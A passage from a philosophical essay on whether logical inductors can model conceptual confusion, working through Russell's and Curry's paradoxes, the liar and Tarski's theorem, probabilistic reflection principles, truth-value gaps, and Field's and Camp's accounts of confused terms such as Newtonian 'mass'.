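For a fair coin, the credences in heads and not-heads are each 0.5 and sum to 1. For "r is a member of itself", every world that obeys Frege's rules makes the sentence both true and false, so the credences in the sentence and its negation are each 1 and sum to 2. A sum above 1 distinguishes an accepted contradiction from uncertainty, which an ordinary credence of 0.5 cannot do.

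A market could use these worlds too, although Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider it. Their method of setting prices already protects against every way of marking sentences true or false, including ways that make both A and "not A" true. Only the definition of a plausible world would need to change. There would also always be at least one plausible world, because a world in which every basic sentence is both true and false makes every combination of them true.

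But the same world would prevent the inductor from ever rejecting anything. "1+1≠2" is true in that world, so its price would have to stay above zero, like the price of an independent sentence. If only the worlds with the fewest contradictions counted, a world excluded today might have to return tomorrow, when a new contradiction is added to the list, but the existing proofs rely on excluded worlds staying excluded.

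Paraconsistent logic also has difficulty keeping naive comprehension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that avoiding explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, virtually requires giving up modus ponens in its usual form. Some logicians keep modus ponens for a new kind of "if", but they then face a paradox due to Haskell Curry. Let c be the collection of every x such that, if x is a member of itself, then 2+2=5. By naive comprehension, if c is a member of itself, then if c is a member of itself, 2+2=5. The repeated supposition seems redundant, so if c is a member of itself, 2+2=5. This is the condition for being a member of c, so c is a member of itself, and therefore 2+2=5.

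This argument doesn't use "not", so tolerating contradictions does not stop it. To block it, one must also deny that the repeated supposition is redundant. According to the encyclopedia, these logics keep the wording of naive comprehension without preserving the principle in any significant sense. These logics change the meaning of "if" instead of "collection", and a person has to choose that change.

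Other researchers measure how badly a set of beliefs conflicts. Garrabrant and colleagues say that work by Matthias Thimm and others on reasoning from inconsistent information is perhaps the closest to their own. One simple measure is how far someone's credences would have to move to become coherent. For example, the child who was certain of three conflicting claims about infinity had a credence of 1 in each. At most two of the claims can be true together, so coherent credences in them can total at most 2. If all three credences change equally, each has to fall to 2/3.

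Frege was certain of Law V and also certain that R is a legitimate condition. These cannot both be true, so on this measure each credence has to fall to 1/2. But the same happens to someone who is certain that a meeting is only on Tuesday and also certain that it is only on Wednesday, so the measure cannot distinguish a defective concept from a mistake about a date. Lowering the credence in Law V to 1/2 also doesn't provide a better law to replace it.

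### A false belief or a defective concept?

Perhaps Frege simply had a false belief about collections. The logic of the paradox does not settle this. Suppose that a village barber, himself a villager, shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. He then shaves himself exactly when he does not, so there is no such barber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Russell's reasoning follows the same pattern. W. V. Quine thought the difference was that people had strongly presumed that Russell's collection existed, whereas nobody had presumed that there was such a barber.

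An inductor with consistent axioms treats the two cases alike. Its prices for "there is such a barber" and "there is such a collection" both go to zero, though only the second refutation forced people to rethink a basic concept.

Matti Eklund's account of inconsistent language could explain the difference. In *Reply to Beall and Priest*, Eklund (2008) calls a principle meaning-constitutive if being disposed to accept it is part of competence with the words involved. He thinks some of these principles are not true. So being disposed to accept a principle can be part of understanding a word even if the word's meaning doesn't make the principle true.

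Applied to Frege, the account would trace the conflict to the rules for using the word "collection". Someone who saw no reason to think that the members of the collection of Fs are exactly the Fs would hardly seem to understand the word, whereas people can understand "barber" without being tempted to believe in the impossible barber. If so, a person can still be tempted to believe naive comprehension after learning that it is false.

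This application goes beyond Eklund's main dispute with JC Beall and Graham Priest, over whether paradoxes such as the liar show that some contradictions are true. Beall and Priest (2007) examine Eklund's case against that view. Kevin Scharp, also writing about truth, argues in *Truth and Aletheic Paradox* (2005) that the rules for "true" require the word both to apply and not to apply to certain sentences.

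These accounts describe conceptual confusion better than a credence does, but they use information that an inductor doesn't have. If Law V, a theorem about primes and a webcam reading were all on the accepted list, nothing would mark Law V as part of what a word means. Someone could add sentences about which principles belong to which words, but they would first have to work that out.

### Finding a better concept

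Calling a concept inconsistent does not provide a replacement. Scharp (2018) argues that we should replace the concept of truth for certain purposes, but someone has to design the new concepts. Frege's own repair failed. In the appendix he proposed that two conditions should have the same extension if they agree about everything except, possibly, the extensions themselves. Cook shows in *Diagonalization, the Liar Paradox, and the Inconsistency of the Formal System* that a version of the liar paradox still arises in the amended system.

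A reasoner might try to find the replacement automatically, by keeping as much of naive comprehension as possible without contradiction. Incurvati and Murzi (2014) discuss this approach in *Maximally Consistent Sets of Instances of Naïve Comprehension* and trace it back to Quine. They report that Vann McGee proved in 1992 that the corresponding approach to truth does not give a unique answer. There are several incompatible ways to keep as many of the rules for "true" as possible and, under minimal assumptions, no program can list the axioms for any of them.

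The condition "x is not a member of itself, and the continuum hypothesis is true" shows how the choice arises for sets. If the hypothesis is true, this condition defines Russell's collection, which is impossible. If it is false, nothing satisfies the condition, and it defines the empty set. So accepting that the condition defines a collection amounts to accepting that the hypothesis is false. Replacing "true" with "false" in the condition gives the opposite result. If ZFC is consistent, we can add to it the assumption that either one of these conditions defines a collection without contradiction, but not that both do. The aim of keeping as much as possible gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

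Ernst Zermelo solved this problem in 1908 by allowing a condition only to select members from a set that already exists. Given any set B, one can form the set of those members of B that are not members of themselves. Russell's reasoning, which produced a contradiction in Frege's system, now shows that this new set cannot be a member of B. Since B can be any set, no set contains everything.

Other repairs give different answers. John von Neumann allowed a collection of all the sets that are not members of themselves, but did not let it be a member of anything. Quine kept a set of everything and restricted the conditions that can define sets. Hamkins (2023), in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, proves a limited version of Law V within standard set theory, for conditions that the theory's language can define. Russell's condition is not one of them, because it refers to "some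 condition", and that language can express generalisations about sets but not about conditions.

An inductor could come closest to making this kind of repair if naive comprehension were a hypothesis instead of being on the accepted list. Suppose "∈" begins without a fixed meaning, and the early prices are 0.9 for a few instances of naive comprehension, including Russell's, 0.04 for Zermelo's axioms and 0.01 for Quine's. Pure logic refutes Russell's instance. If the remaining hypotheses kept their proportions, Zermelo's axioms would rise to 0.4 and Quine's to 0.1. By its own reasoning, the inductor would have moved away from a contradictory concept and towards some of the concepts that people adopted.

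However, the other half of the probability would be on theories that may have nothing to do with collections. Since "∈" has no fixed meaning, it could stand for "is taller than" or "shaves", and consistent theories of those relations avoid Russell's contradiction just as Zermelo's theory does. Zermelo wanted axioms strict enough to exclude the contradictions but still allow the valuable parts of Cantor's work. An inductor could be used for the same purpose only if someone first specified which parts were valuable.

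## The liar sentence and the concept of truth

The everyday rule for the word "true" is that "S is true" holds exactly when S does. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This rule leads to a contradiction that people have known about since ancient times, whereas the contradiction in Frege's rules for collections went unnoticed for nine years.

### From the liar to Tarski's theorem

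Let λ be the sentence "λ is not true". The rule then gives

λ is true if and only if λ is not true.

If λ is true, then what it states holds, so λ is not true. If λ is not true, then what it states also holds, so λ is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) begins with a variant, "The first sentence in this essay is a lie."

One response to the liar sentence is to ban sentences that refer to themselves. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) argues that this would ban too much, because a sentence can refer to itself by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, claims to have little confidence in anything the eventual winner says that day. If Smith wins, the remark refers to itself, though nothing in its grammar shows this.

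Such sentences are unavoidable in arithmetic too. Logicians give every sentence a code number, so that a formula about numbers can describe sentences. The diagonal lemma, which goes back to Gödel, then gives, for any formula F, a sentence S such that the axioms prove "S if and only if F holds of S's code number".

Alfred Tarski used this lemma in 1933 to show that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. Suppose such a theory had a formula True and proved "True(S) if and only if S" for every sentence S. Applying the lemma to "not True" gives a sentence λ that the theory proves equivalent to "not True(λ)". But the theory also proves that λ is equivalent to True(λ), so it is inconsistent. To avoid this, Tarski defined truth for one language in a second, richer language, truth for the second in a third, and so on.

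The theorem also limits credences. Mercier and colleagues use it to show that no formula of arithmetic defines a probability function that gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. A logical inductor's limiting prices can be defined in arithmetic, because a program computes each day's prices, so "has a limiting price of 1" cannot mean the same as "is true". For example, the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is true, but its limiting price is below 1.

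### A sentence about its own price

Garrabrant and colleagues replace truth in the liar with a price. Using the diagonal lemma, they construct for each day n a sentence χₙ such that

χₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < p,

where Pₙ(χₙ) is the sentence's own price on day n and p is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Take p = 0.8. If the price on day n is 30 cents, the sentence is true and the price looks much too low. If the price is 95 cents, the sentence is false and the price looks much too high.

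They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. Growing confident that the claim is true makes it false, and growing confident that it is false makes it true. Their paradox resistance theorem shows where an inductor ends up:

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n grows.

Suppose instead that the price of χₙ on day n were 70 cents on infinitely many days. Each of those sentences would be true, because 70 is less than 80. A trader could buy a share each time and gain 30 cents once the deductive process confirmed the price. It could limit its risk by waiting for earlier bets to settle before making new ones. If the price were 90 cents on infinitely many days, those sentences would be false, and a trader could sell shares for 90 cents that turn out to be worth nothing. Neither trader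 has to predict anything, because the price already determines whether the sentence is true.

The framework bans trades that jump with the price, because a trader that switched from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents could profit at any price. The traders in the proof therefore reduce their orders gradually. On day 100, for example, the buyer orders a full share at 79 cents or less, half a share at 79.5 cents and nothing at 80 cents. The range over which the order shrinks narrows each day, which forces the price closer to 80 cents.

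The price can still be slightly above or below 80 cents, which determines whether χₙ is true. Another of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems implies that the fraction of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8. They don't prove that the fraction converges, but if it does, it converges to 0.8. If an efficient method could pick out days on which the price was more than 80% likely to land just below 80 cents, traders would use it to buy χₙ on those days.

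An inductor can therefore describe its own prices well but not with perfect precision. For example, a sentence can be defined to be true exactly when its price on some future day is below 50 cents. The inductor gives this sentence a probability near 0 conditional on that price being exactly 50 cents, since the sentence would then be false, but a probability of about 0.5 conditional on the price being extremely close to 50 cents.

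### Why this does not resolve the liar

Anyone with enough computing power can find out whether χₙ is true by running the algorithm for n days and reading the price. The deductive process eventually lists either χₙ or its negation, and the price of χₙ then goes to 1 or 0. Before that, the inductor has logical uncertainty about a computation that includes its own price. "Price", "day n" and "less than" all have exact meanings, so no concept in χₙ is defective.

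Garrabrant and colleagues call these sentences probabilistic versions of the liar, but think they may be most similar to the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a day he does not expect. That puzzle is also about what someone will believe at a certain time.

Removing the date makes the sentence harder for the inductor but still doesn't turn it into the liar. Let χ be true exactly when its own limiting price is below 0.8. Its price has a definite limit, so χ has a definite truth value. Now suppose that the axioms prove only truths. If they proved χ, its limiting price would be 1, which would make it false. If they refuted χ, its limiting price would be 0, which would make it true. So the axioms do neither, and the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. This argument doesn't rule out a limit of 0.5, in which case χ would be true but its price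 would not converge to 1.

Modeling the liar sentence itself would require adding the word "true" to the inductor's language. Garrabrant and colleagues do not do this, but their theorems show what would happen.

If the accepted list contained the everyday rule for every sentence, including those that contain "true", the list would become contradictory and the criterion would then allow any prices, as with Frege's Law V. Before that happened, the inductor could represent someone who trusts the rule and has not noticed the problem.

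Suppose instead that "True" starts as a symbol with no rules. The axioms of arithmetic still prove that λ is equivalent to "not True(λ)", so they refute the everyday rule for λ, and the price of that instance goes to 0. The limiting prices of λ and True(λ) must add up to 1, but they could be 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.6 and 0.4. Traders force the price of χₙ towards 80 cents because a computation will show who was right, but no computation will ever settle λ, so nothing forces its price towards any particular value. The inductor also fails the second test here, because a price of 0.3 for λ looks the same as a price of 0.3 for an ordinary independent sentence.

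### Truth-value gaps

In *Outline of a theory of truth* (1975), Saul Kripke allows some sentences to be neither true nor false. An MIT handout, *The Central Theorems of Kripke’s Theory of Truth*, explains why this is needed. If every sentence must be true or false, we have to choose a set of sentences to which "true" applies. That choice affects which sentences hold, and because of the liar sentence, the sentences that hold never match the set we chose.

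Kripke builds up the set in stages. At first, no sentence about truth has a value. Arithmetic makes "0 = 0" true, so at the next stage "'0 = 0' is true" is true, and so on. Later stages add values but never change earlier ones, and eventually there is nothing left to add. λ never receives a value, because it could receive one only if it already had one. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it receives a value by this process.

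This distinguishes the liar from a sentence about a distant digit of pi, which arithmetic makes true or false at the start even if nobody knows which. But MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) criticizes these languages for lacking a predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and for leaving many useful sentences undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

### The reflection principle

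That draft, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, proposes a probability function P as an alternative to a truth predicate. The function assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences that contain a symbol for P itself. Ideally, it would describe itself exactly. For all fractions a and b, this would mean

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

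*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why no function P can satisfy this principle. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the principle requires P to assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and so to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and the principle read from right to left makes P(G) less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

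Christiano and his co-authors keep only the direction from left to right:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, illustrates it with a statement W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(W) were 0.2, P would assign probability 1 to "P(W) is between 0.1 and 0.25". That implies W, so P(W) would have to be 1. If P(W) were 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to "P(W) is between 0.4 and 0.6". That implies W is false, so P(W) would have to be 0. The only value left is 0.3. At that value, P assigns probability 1 to "P(W) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001", and the same holds for any narrower interval around 0.3. But P assigns only probability 0.3 to "P(W) is below 0.3", so it cannot assign probability 1 to "P(W) is exactly 0.3".

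To prove that such a function exists, the four theorists start with any coherent probability function and list all the correct statements of this kind about its values. They then consider the functions that assign probability 1 to everything on the list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is related to the one that guarantees safe prices in logical induction, shows that some function assigns probability 1 to everything on its own list. The proof does not show how to compute one.

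They conclude that Tarski's theorem arises, in a sense, only because reasoning about complete certainty requires "infinite precision". This overstates what P can replace. The weaker principle allows the sentence G, which ruled out the exact one, but requires it to have probability 1. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", P assigns probability 1 to a sentence that is false when the symbol "P" is read as referring to the function P. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022), a later study of probabilities that apply to themselves, similarly notes that probability 1 does not entail truth. The weaker principle avoids the liar by allowing this gap, which the everyday concept of truth does not permit.

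According to the walkthrough, the function P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement of the principle it satisfies, because doing so leads back to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* also shows that P cannot assign even a positive probability to its own coherence together with a version of the principle stated inside the language.

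The announcement also mentions a hope of treating Frege's sets the same way, though it says this "could easily not work out at all". For any condition, there would be a set S such that the probability that x is in S equals the probability that x satisfies the condition. For Russell's condition, "x is not a member of itself", the probability that S is a member of itself would have to equal the probability that it is not, so both would be 1/2.

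### A range instead of a number

Campbell-Moore combines probability with Kripke's stages, starting from a set of weighted possible worlds. At each stage, a sentence may be true in some worlds, false in others and still undecided in the rest. Suppose three worlds have equal weight, and a sentence is true in the first, false in the second and undecided in the third. Its probability is then at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. So "its probability is at least 0.3" is true and "its probability is at least 0.7" is false, while "its probability is at least 0.5" stays undecided until the original sentence gets a value in the third world.

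The liar gets no value in any world, so its probability is the full range from 0 to 1, while a fair coin's probability of landing heads is exactly 1/2. The model does better on the second test than a logical inductor because its probabilities distinguish the liar from a coin. But the problem with "true" remains. In Campbell-Moore's final model, "true" applies neither to λ nor to its negation. Since λ is the sentence "λ is not true", λ holds in the model even though the model's word "true" does not apply to it.

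Campbell-Moore also criticises the 2013 construction for violating the Gaifman condition. This condition requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number from 0 to n has it. For one property, the construction assigns probability 1 to some number having it, but for every n, it assigns probability 0 to at least one number from 0 to n having it.

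The 30 percent statement shows a milder version of this. "P(W) is below 0.3" has probability 0.3, and it is equivalent to "for some whole number k above 0, P(W) is below 0.3 − 1/k". But under the reflection principle, "P(W) is below 0.3 − 1/k" has probability 0 for each particular k. So avoiding the contradiction through a small loss of precision depends on giving some probability to a k larger than any number we could name.

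Requiring the Gaifman condition also has a drawback. Mercier and colleagues prove that if an ordinary probability function for arithmetic satisfies the condition and gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1, it must give every truth probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Tarski's theorem then implies that no formula of arithmetic can define the function. Campbell-Moore's model can satisfy a version of the condition because it does not assign every sentence a single number.

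### Who finds the substitute?

People designed all of these substitutes for the everyday concept of truth. According to the announcement of the reflection principle, Christiano arrived at a week-long workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem, and the group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. One that seemed as if it might work appeared a day after the workshop was due to end. The group had a use for the result in mind and was choosing which features of truth to keep and which to give up.

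A logical inductor does something resembling part of this work. Garrabrant and colleagues' introspection theorem applies to any sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write down quickly. If the price of φₙ on day n is between two bounds, by a margin that can shrink towards zero, then the price of "the price of φₙ on day n is between these bounds" approaches 1. This property is close to the 2013 reflection principle, but nobody has to add it as an axiom, because traders would exploit a market that lacked it. A logical inductor is also computable, unlike the 2013 function.

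But the inductor acquires accurate beliefs about prices, which its language could already describe. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the everyday concept of truth with prices when they wrote χₙ in place of λ. The inductor does not start with that concept, discover that it is defective and switch to prices.

An inductor could come somewhat closer if "True" began as a symbol without rules. Tarski's remedy starts by restricting the everyday rule to sentences that don't contain "True". The restricted rule is consistent with arithmetic, and a program can list all its instances, so the uniform non-dogmatism theorem guarantees a positive limiting probability that "True" obeys all of them. But the same theorem gives positive probability to the hypothesis that "True" applies only to sentences with an even code number. The deductive process supplies nothing to decide between the two hypotheses, and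 neither Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems nor the work on reflection shows an inductor settling on Tarski's rule because it serves the purpose for which people wanted the word "true".

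## Newton's mass: one word for two quantities

Unlike Frege's rules for collections, Newton's rules for the word "mass" do not contradict each other, so deduction alone could not have revealed a problem with the word. Physicists discovered the problem by studying light and fast-moving particles. Relativity has two quantities that each match part of what Newtonians believed about mass.

One is rest mass, m, which is the mass that a measurement gives when the body is not moving relative to the person measuring it. The other is relativistic mass, M, which grows with speed:

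M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. For a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c, the square root is 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1.25 kg. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the two quantities differ by only half a trillionth of a kilogram, and nobody in Newton's time could have noticed.

Newtonians believed that observers moving at different steady speeds all find the same mass for a body, and that momentum is mass times velocity. In relativity, the first claim is true only of rest mass, because observers who disagree about a body's speed also disagree about its relativistic mass. The second is true only of relativistic mass. The body in the example has a momentum of 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, in units of one kilogram times the speed of light, but its rest mass times its velocity is only 0.6.

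### Partial denotation

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, Hartry Field (1973) argued that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton's word stood for. Newtonians relied on both claims, and either choice would make one of them false. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the view, "mass" partially referred to each quantity, a relation also called partial denotation.

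Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds the same pattern in an older word, "heavier". Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and they used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the surface of the Earth, where an object with more mass also weighs more. But a 3 kg rock on the moon has more mass than a 1 kg rock on Earth and only about half the weight. Field thinks that "heavier than" "sort of stood for" both relations, having more mass and having more weight, and that there is no determinate answer to whether the moon rock was "heavier" as people then used the word. No third relation is a better candidate, and if the word had stood for nothing, nobody before Newton would have said anything true in calling one thing heavier than another.

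Thomas Kuhn, in a passage included in *Meaning spaces*, held a rival view. He claimed that "mass" refers to different things in Newton's theory and Einstein's, because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einstein's can turn into energy. On this view, we still have to explain what Newton's word referred to, if it was neither of the quantities that relativity recognises.

Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, state the rule for truth that goes with Field's 1973 account. A sentence is true if it is true on every precise reading, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. "The sun has more mass than the Earth" is therefore true. "Mass is the same in every frame" and "momentum is mass times velocity" are neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false, because no reading makes both true.

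### Weights on the two readings

Partial denotation doesn't involve numbers, but anyone who thinks that confusion is uncertainty about readings can add them. Suppose a person who knows relativity gives a weight of 0.7 to the reading "rest mass" and 0.3 to "relativistic mass". As with "infinity plus 8 equals infinity", the weights directly give this person's credences, which are 0.7 in "mass is the same in every frame", 0.3 in "momentum is mass times velocity", and 0 in the conjunction of the two.

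A Newtonian is confident of all three. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the credences in the two claims always add up to 1 and the conjunction always gets 0. Newton's second law, that force is mass times acceleration, makes the mismatch worse. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that this law does not hold in general for relativistic mass, although the momentum formula does. The law also fails for rest mass. At 0.6c, accelerating the 1 kg body in its direction of motion takes about 1.95 newtons for each metre per second squared, and accelerating it sideways takes 1.25. So the mixture gives the second law, as a general claim, a credence of 0, although Newtonians were probably surer of it than of any other law.

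The mixture does describe someone who has noticed the ambiguity. For example, a physics student might read "mass" in old lecture notes and not know which convention the lecturer used. The student would be right to reject the conjunction while remaining unsure about each claim, and could resolve the uncertainty by asking the lecturer.

A defender can't explain the Newtonian's confidence by saying that the Newtonian had the two readings and their weights only implicitly, because implicit weights give the same three credences as explicit ones.

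The word "mass" may change its meaning from one sentence to the next. Frost-Arnold and Beebe call views of this kind contextualist, and describe a version by Philip Kitcher in which each use of a word refers to whatever the speaker mainly intended on that occasion. If "mass" means rest mass in the first claim and relativistic mass in the second, both claims are true, and so is their conjunction, as long as the word can change its meaning halfway through. But Newtonians also reason from the claims together. A Newtonian who finds that a body has a mass of 1 kg at rest will conclude that it still has a mass of 1 kg at 0.6c, and so has a momentum of 0.6, when the true figure is 0.75. If the word had changed its meaning between the steps, the Newtonian would have been equivocating, but the Newtonian used it in the same way throughout.

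Other words might change their meanings along with "mass". In the 2000 paper, Field argues that the possible readings of different words can be linked. He illustrates this with people who develop the complex numbers independently and write the two square roots of −1 as "/" and "\". Nothing determines which of these is our i, but once we match one of them to i, the other has to be −i. In the same way, we could read "momentum" as rest mass times velocity whenever we read "mass" as rest mass. Both of the Newtonian's claims would then be true. But Newtonians also believed that collisions leave total momentum unchanged, and this reading would make that belief false at high speeds.

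A better reply is that the calculation assumed someone who knows relativity, and the Newtonian doesn't. A Newtonian who somehow considered the two readings separately would accept both claims under either reading, because they would expect relativistic mass and rest mass to be equal at every speed. All three credences could then be 0.99. These numbers are right, but they no longer depend on the weights, since 0.1 and 0.9 would work as well as 0.7 and 0.3. The Newtonian is confident because they believe there is only one quantity.

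### Believing in a single quantity

Garrabrant and colleagues use what they call logically uncertain variables to represent quantities whose values a reasoner has not yet worked out. Such a variable is a formula with a gap for a number, where the axioms prove that exactly one number fits, even if the reasoner doesn't know which. One of their examples is the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise.

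For a variable X with a value between 0 and 1, they define the expected value on a given day from share prices, using k evenly spaced thresholds:

E(X) = (1/k) × [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + ... + P("X > (k−1)/k")].

To apply this to mass, take 2 kg as the unit, so that 1 kg is 0.5 and 1.25 kg is 0.625, and use eight thresholds. Suppose someone is sure that a body has a single mass, and assigns probability 0.7 to 1 kg and 0.3 to 1.25 kg. The shares for thresholds 0, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8 each cost a dollar, the share in "X > 4/8" costs 30 cents, and the rest cost nothing. The expected value is 4.3/8 = 0.5375, or 1.075 kg. This is a sensible estimate for someone with a poor set of scales, but for the student with the lecture notes it would average the answers to two different questions.

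The requirement that exactly one number fits X matters because Garrabrant and colleagues treat "X < 0.5" as shorthand for "every number that fits X is less than 0.5". Suppose X is "the rest mass or the relativistic mass of this body", and both 0.5 and 0.625 fit. Then "X > 0.5" is false because 0.5 fits, and "X ≤ 0.5" is also false because 0.625 fits. The formula for the expected value returns the smaller number, 0.5, which represents 1 kg.

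The Newtonian instead describes mass as "the number that is the same in every frame and equals momentum divided by velocity". No number fits this description for a moving body, so every claim about all the numbers that fit is true, because there are none to make it false. Both "X > 0.9" and "X < 0.1" are therefore true. The expected value comes out as 1, which is 2 kg on this scale and would be 10 kg if we had taken 10 kg as the unit.

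Garrabrant and colleagues exclude both cases by definition, but they allow for a reasoner who has not yet noticed that the value is unique. Such a reasoner might price "X is between 0.6 and 0.7" and "X is between 0.7 and 0.8" at 90 cents each. A simple average, which multiplies the lower end of each range by its price and adds the results, would give 0.54 + 0.63 = 1.17, which is more than X can be. They use thresholds instead because these keep the expected value between 0 and 1 whatever the prices are. This early confusion goes away because the axioms prove that the value is unique. The Newtonian, by contrast, is confident that one number fits when none does.

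There are at least two ways to give a logical inductor this confidence, neither of which Garrabrant and colleagues discuss. One is to put Newton's laws on the accepted list, with "mass" as a symbol that always has exactly one value. If the list later includes laboratory results that conflict with the laws, the criterion permits any prices, as it did with Frege's Law V.

A better approach is to leave the laws off the list and look at the price of a separate sentence, U, which states that exactly one quantity is both the same in every frame and equal to momentum divided by velocity. If U costs 99 cents, the inductor is at least 99 percent confident of the Newtonian's two claims and of their conjunction. Because it is not certain, laboratory results can lower the price of U to zero without making the list contradictory. The inductor has always priced sentences about "the quantity that is the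 same in every frame" separately from sentences about "momentum divided by velocity". Once the results refute U, it can estimate the first quantity at 1 kg and the second at 1.25 kg.

So the inductor can represent the confused state and also leave it, though it leaves by learning from experiments. Whoever builds the model helps by defining "mass" through two claims that later turn out to describe different quantities. The old word is harder to model. We can turn the Newtonian's description into a variable by giving it the value 0 whenever no single number fits. Its expected value is then 0.99 kg when U costs 99 cents, and it falls to zero as the price of U does. But people who learned relativity did not conclude that bodies have no mass. They kept the word and gave it one of the two new meanings, and the prices do not determine how to do that.

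The price of U also helps with the second test. It is close to a dollar for the person with the poor scales, who is uncertain about a value, and close to zero for the student with the lecture notes, who is uncertain about a word. But if Newton had been right about the universe, a physicist could have exactly the same prices as our Newtonian and not be confused. Nothing inside the inductor distinguishes the two, so this kind of confusion depends partly on what the world is like.

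### One name for two ants

The philosopher Joseph Camp went further and denied that calling someone confused describes their mind at all. In Camp's example, as Frost-Arnold and Beebe retell it, Fred buys an ant colony from a pet shop owner who tells him that every colony has just one big ant. Fred names his colony's big ant Charley. But the colony has two big ants, Ant A and Ant B, and Fred never realises this.

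Suppose Fred sees Ant A eat a grape and Ant B eat a raisin, and concludes that Charley ate both. If each use of "Charley" referred to the ant Fred was watching at the time, both premises would be true, but Fred would have equivocated. Camp thinks this is the wrong criticism, because Fred uses "Charley" as a single name and his argument has a good form. In *The Logic of Confusion*, MacFarlane explains that for Camp, to call Fred confused is to take the position that we should judge his reasoning charitably. Camp concludes that Fred's claims about Charley, including "Charley is an ant", are neither true nor false, and that we need some other standard for deciding which of his arguments are valid.

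Camp's standard uses two imaginary experts, Sam and Sal. Each interprets the confused word in a different unconfused way and investigates the simple sentences that contain it. A sentence gets one of four values:

- Yes, if at least one expert says yes and neither says no.
- No, if at least one says no and neither says yes.
- Unknown, if neither gives an answer.
- Yes-and-no, if they disagree.

An argument is valid if the conclusion has some expert's support whenever the premises do, and no expert rejects the conclusion when no expert rejects any of the premises. Camp uses this standard because Fred should want to preserve the experts' good advice, even though he could not guess how they see his colony.

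MacFarlane's main objection concerns compound sentences, and it applies to Newton. If Sam reads "mass" as rest mass and Sal reads it as relativistic mass, Sam accepts "mass is the same in every frame" and rejects "momentum is mass times velocity", while Sal does the reverse. Both claims therefore get the value yes-and-no. Both experts would reject the conjunction, but it also gets yes-and-no, because Camp's rules calculate its value from the values of its parts. Camp noticed this anomaly and accepted it. MacFarlane thinks it removes the reason for using the standard, because the value of a compound sentence no longer reflects what either expert would advise.

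The logic also rejects the ordinary argument from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". Suppose one ant is in the tunnel, the other is not, and neither has escaped. "Charley is in the tunnel or has escaped" and "Charley is not in the tunnel" both get yes-and-no, while "Charley has escaped" gets a plain no. So Fred may not use this argument, even though the aim was to count his reasoning as valid wherever ours would be.

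MacFarlane agrees with Camp that Fred's claims lack truth values and that Fred is not equivocating, but he explains the lack of equivocation psychologically. Fred has one mental file that receives information from two ants, whereas equivocation would require two files and careless filing. Confusion is therefore a condition of Fred's mind, even though Camp had shown that it is not simply a matter of believing falsehoods. Dyslexia, likewise, is a fact about how someone's mind works but not simply a matter of false belief. MacFarlane also notes that we could excuse Fred without changing our logic, just as people who know that MacFarlane is colour-blind excuse his mismatched socks.

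As a replacement, MacFarlane tentatively suggests truth from a perspective. From one perspective "Charley" refers to Ant A, and from the other it refers to Ant B. An argument is valid if it preserves truth from every perspective. All of ordinary logic is then valid, and the sentence "mass is the same in every frame and momentum is mass times velocity" is false from both perspectives, as it should be.

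This fits easily into a logical inductor, because each perspective is an ordinary assignment of true and false. But weighting the perspectives gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0 again. MacFarlane's proposal is meant as a standard for judging arguments, not as a description of how confident Fred is. We get Fred's confidence wrong if we treat it as an average over perspectives he doesn't know about.

### When should a share pay?

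A logical inductor gets its prices from bets, so each account of confusion needs a rule for settling those bets. For example, if Fred has paid 60 cents for a share in "Charley is eating", and Ant A is eating but Ant B is not, the rule has to determine whether Fred gets his dollar.

If Fred's claims have no truth values, the natural answer is to call off the bet and return the 60 cents. The same would apply to every share in a sentence about Charley, including "Charley is an ant". But a trader can't gain or lose on a share that always returns its price, so nothing would push the price up or down. It could stay at 3 cents or 97 cents forever, so under this rule the price of a confused sentence is not a credence.

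Other rules do pay out. The table applies several to the two claims about mass, assuming relativity is correct. The philosophers didn't propose these as market rules, but each of the first three follows a standard from their debate.

| A share pays 1 dollar if the sentence is | Mass is the same in every frame | Mass is not the same in every frame | Both claims about mass | At least one of the two claims |
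|---|---|---|---|---|
| true on every reading | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| true on some reading | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
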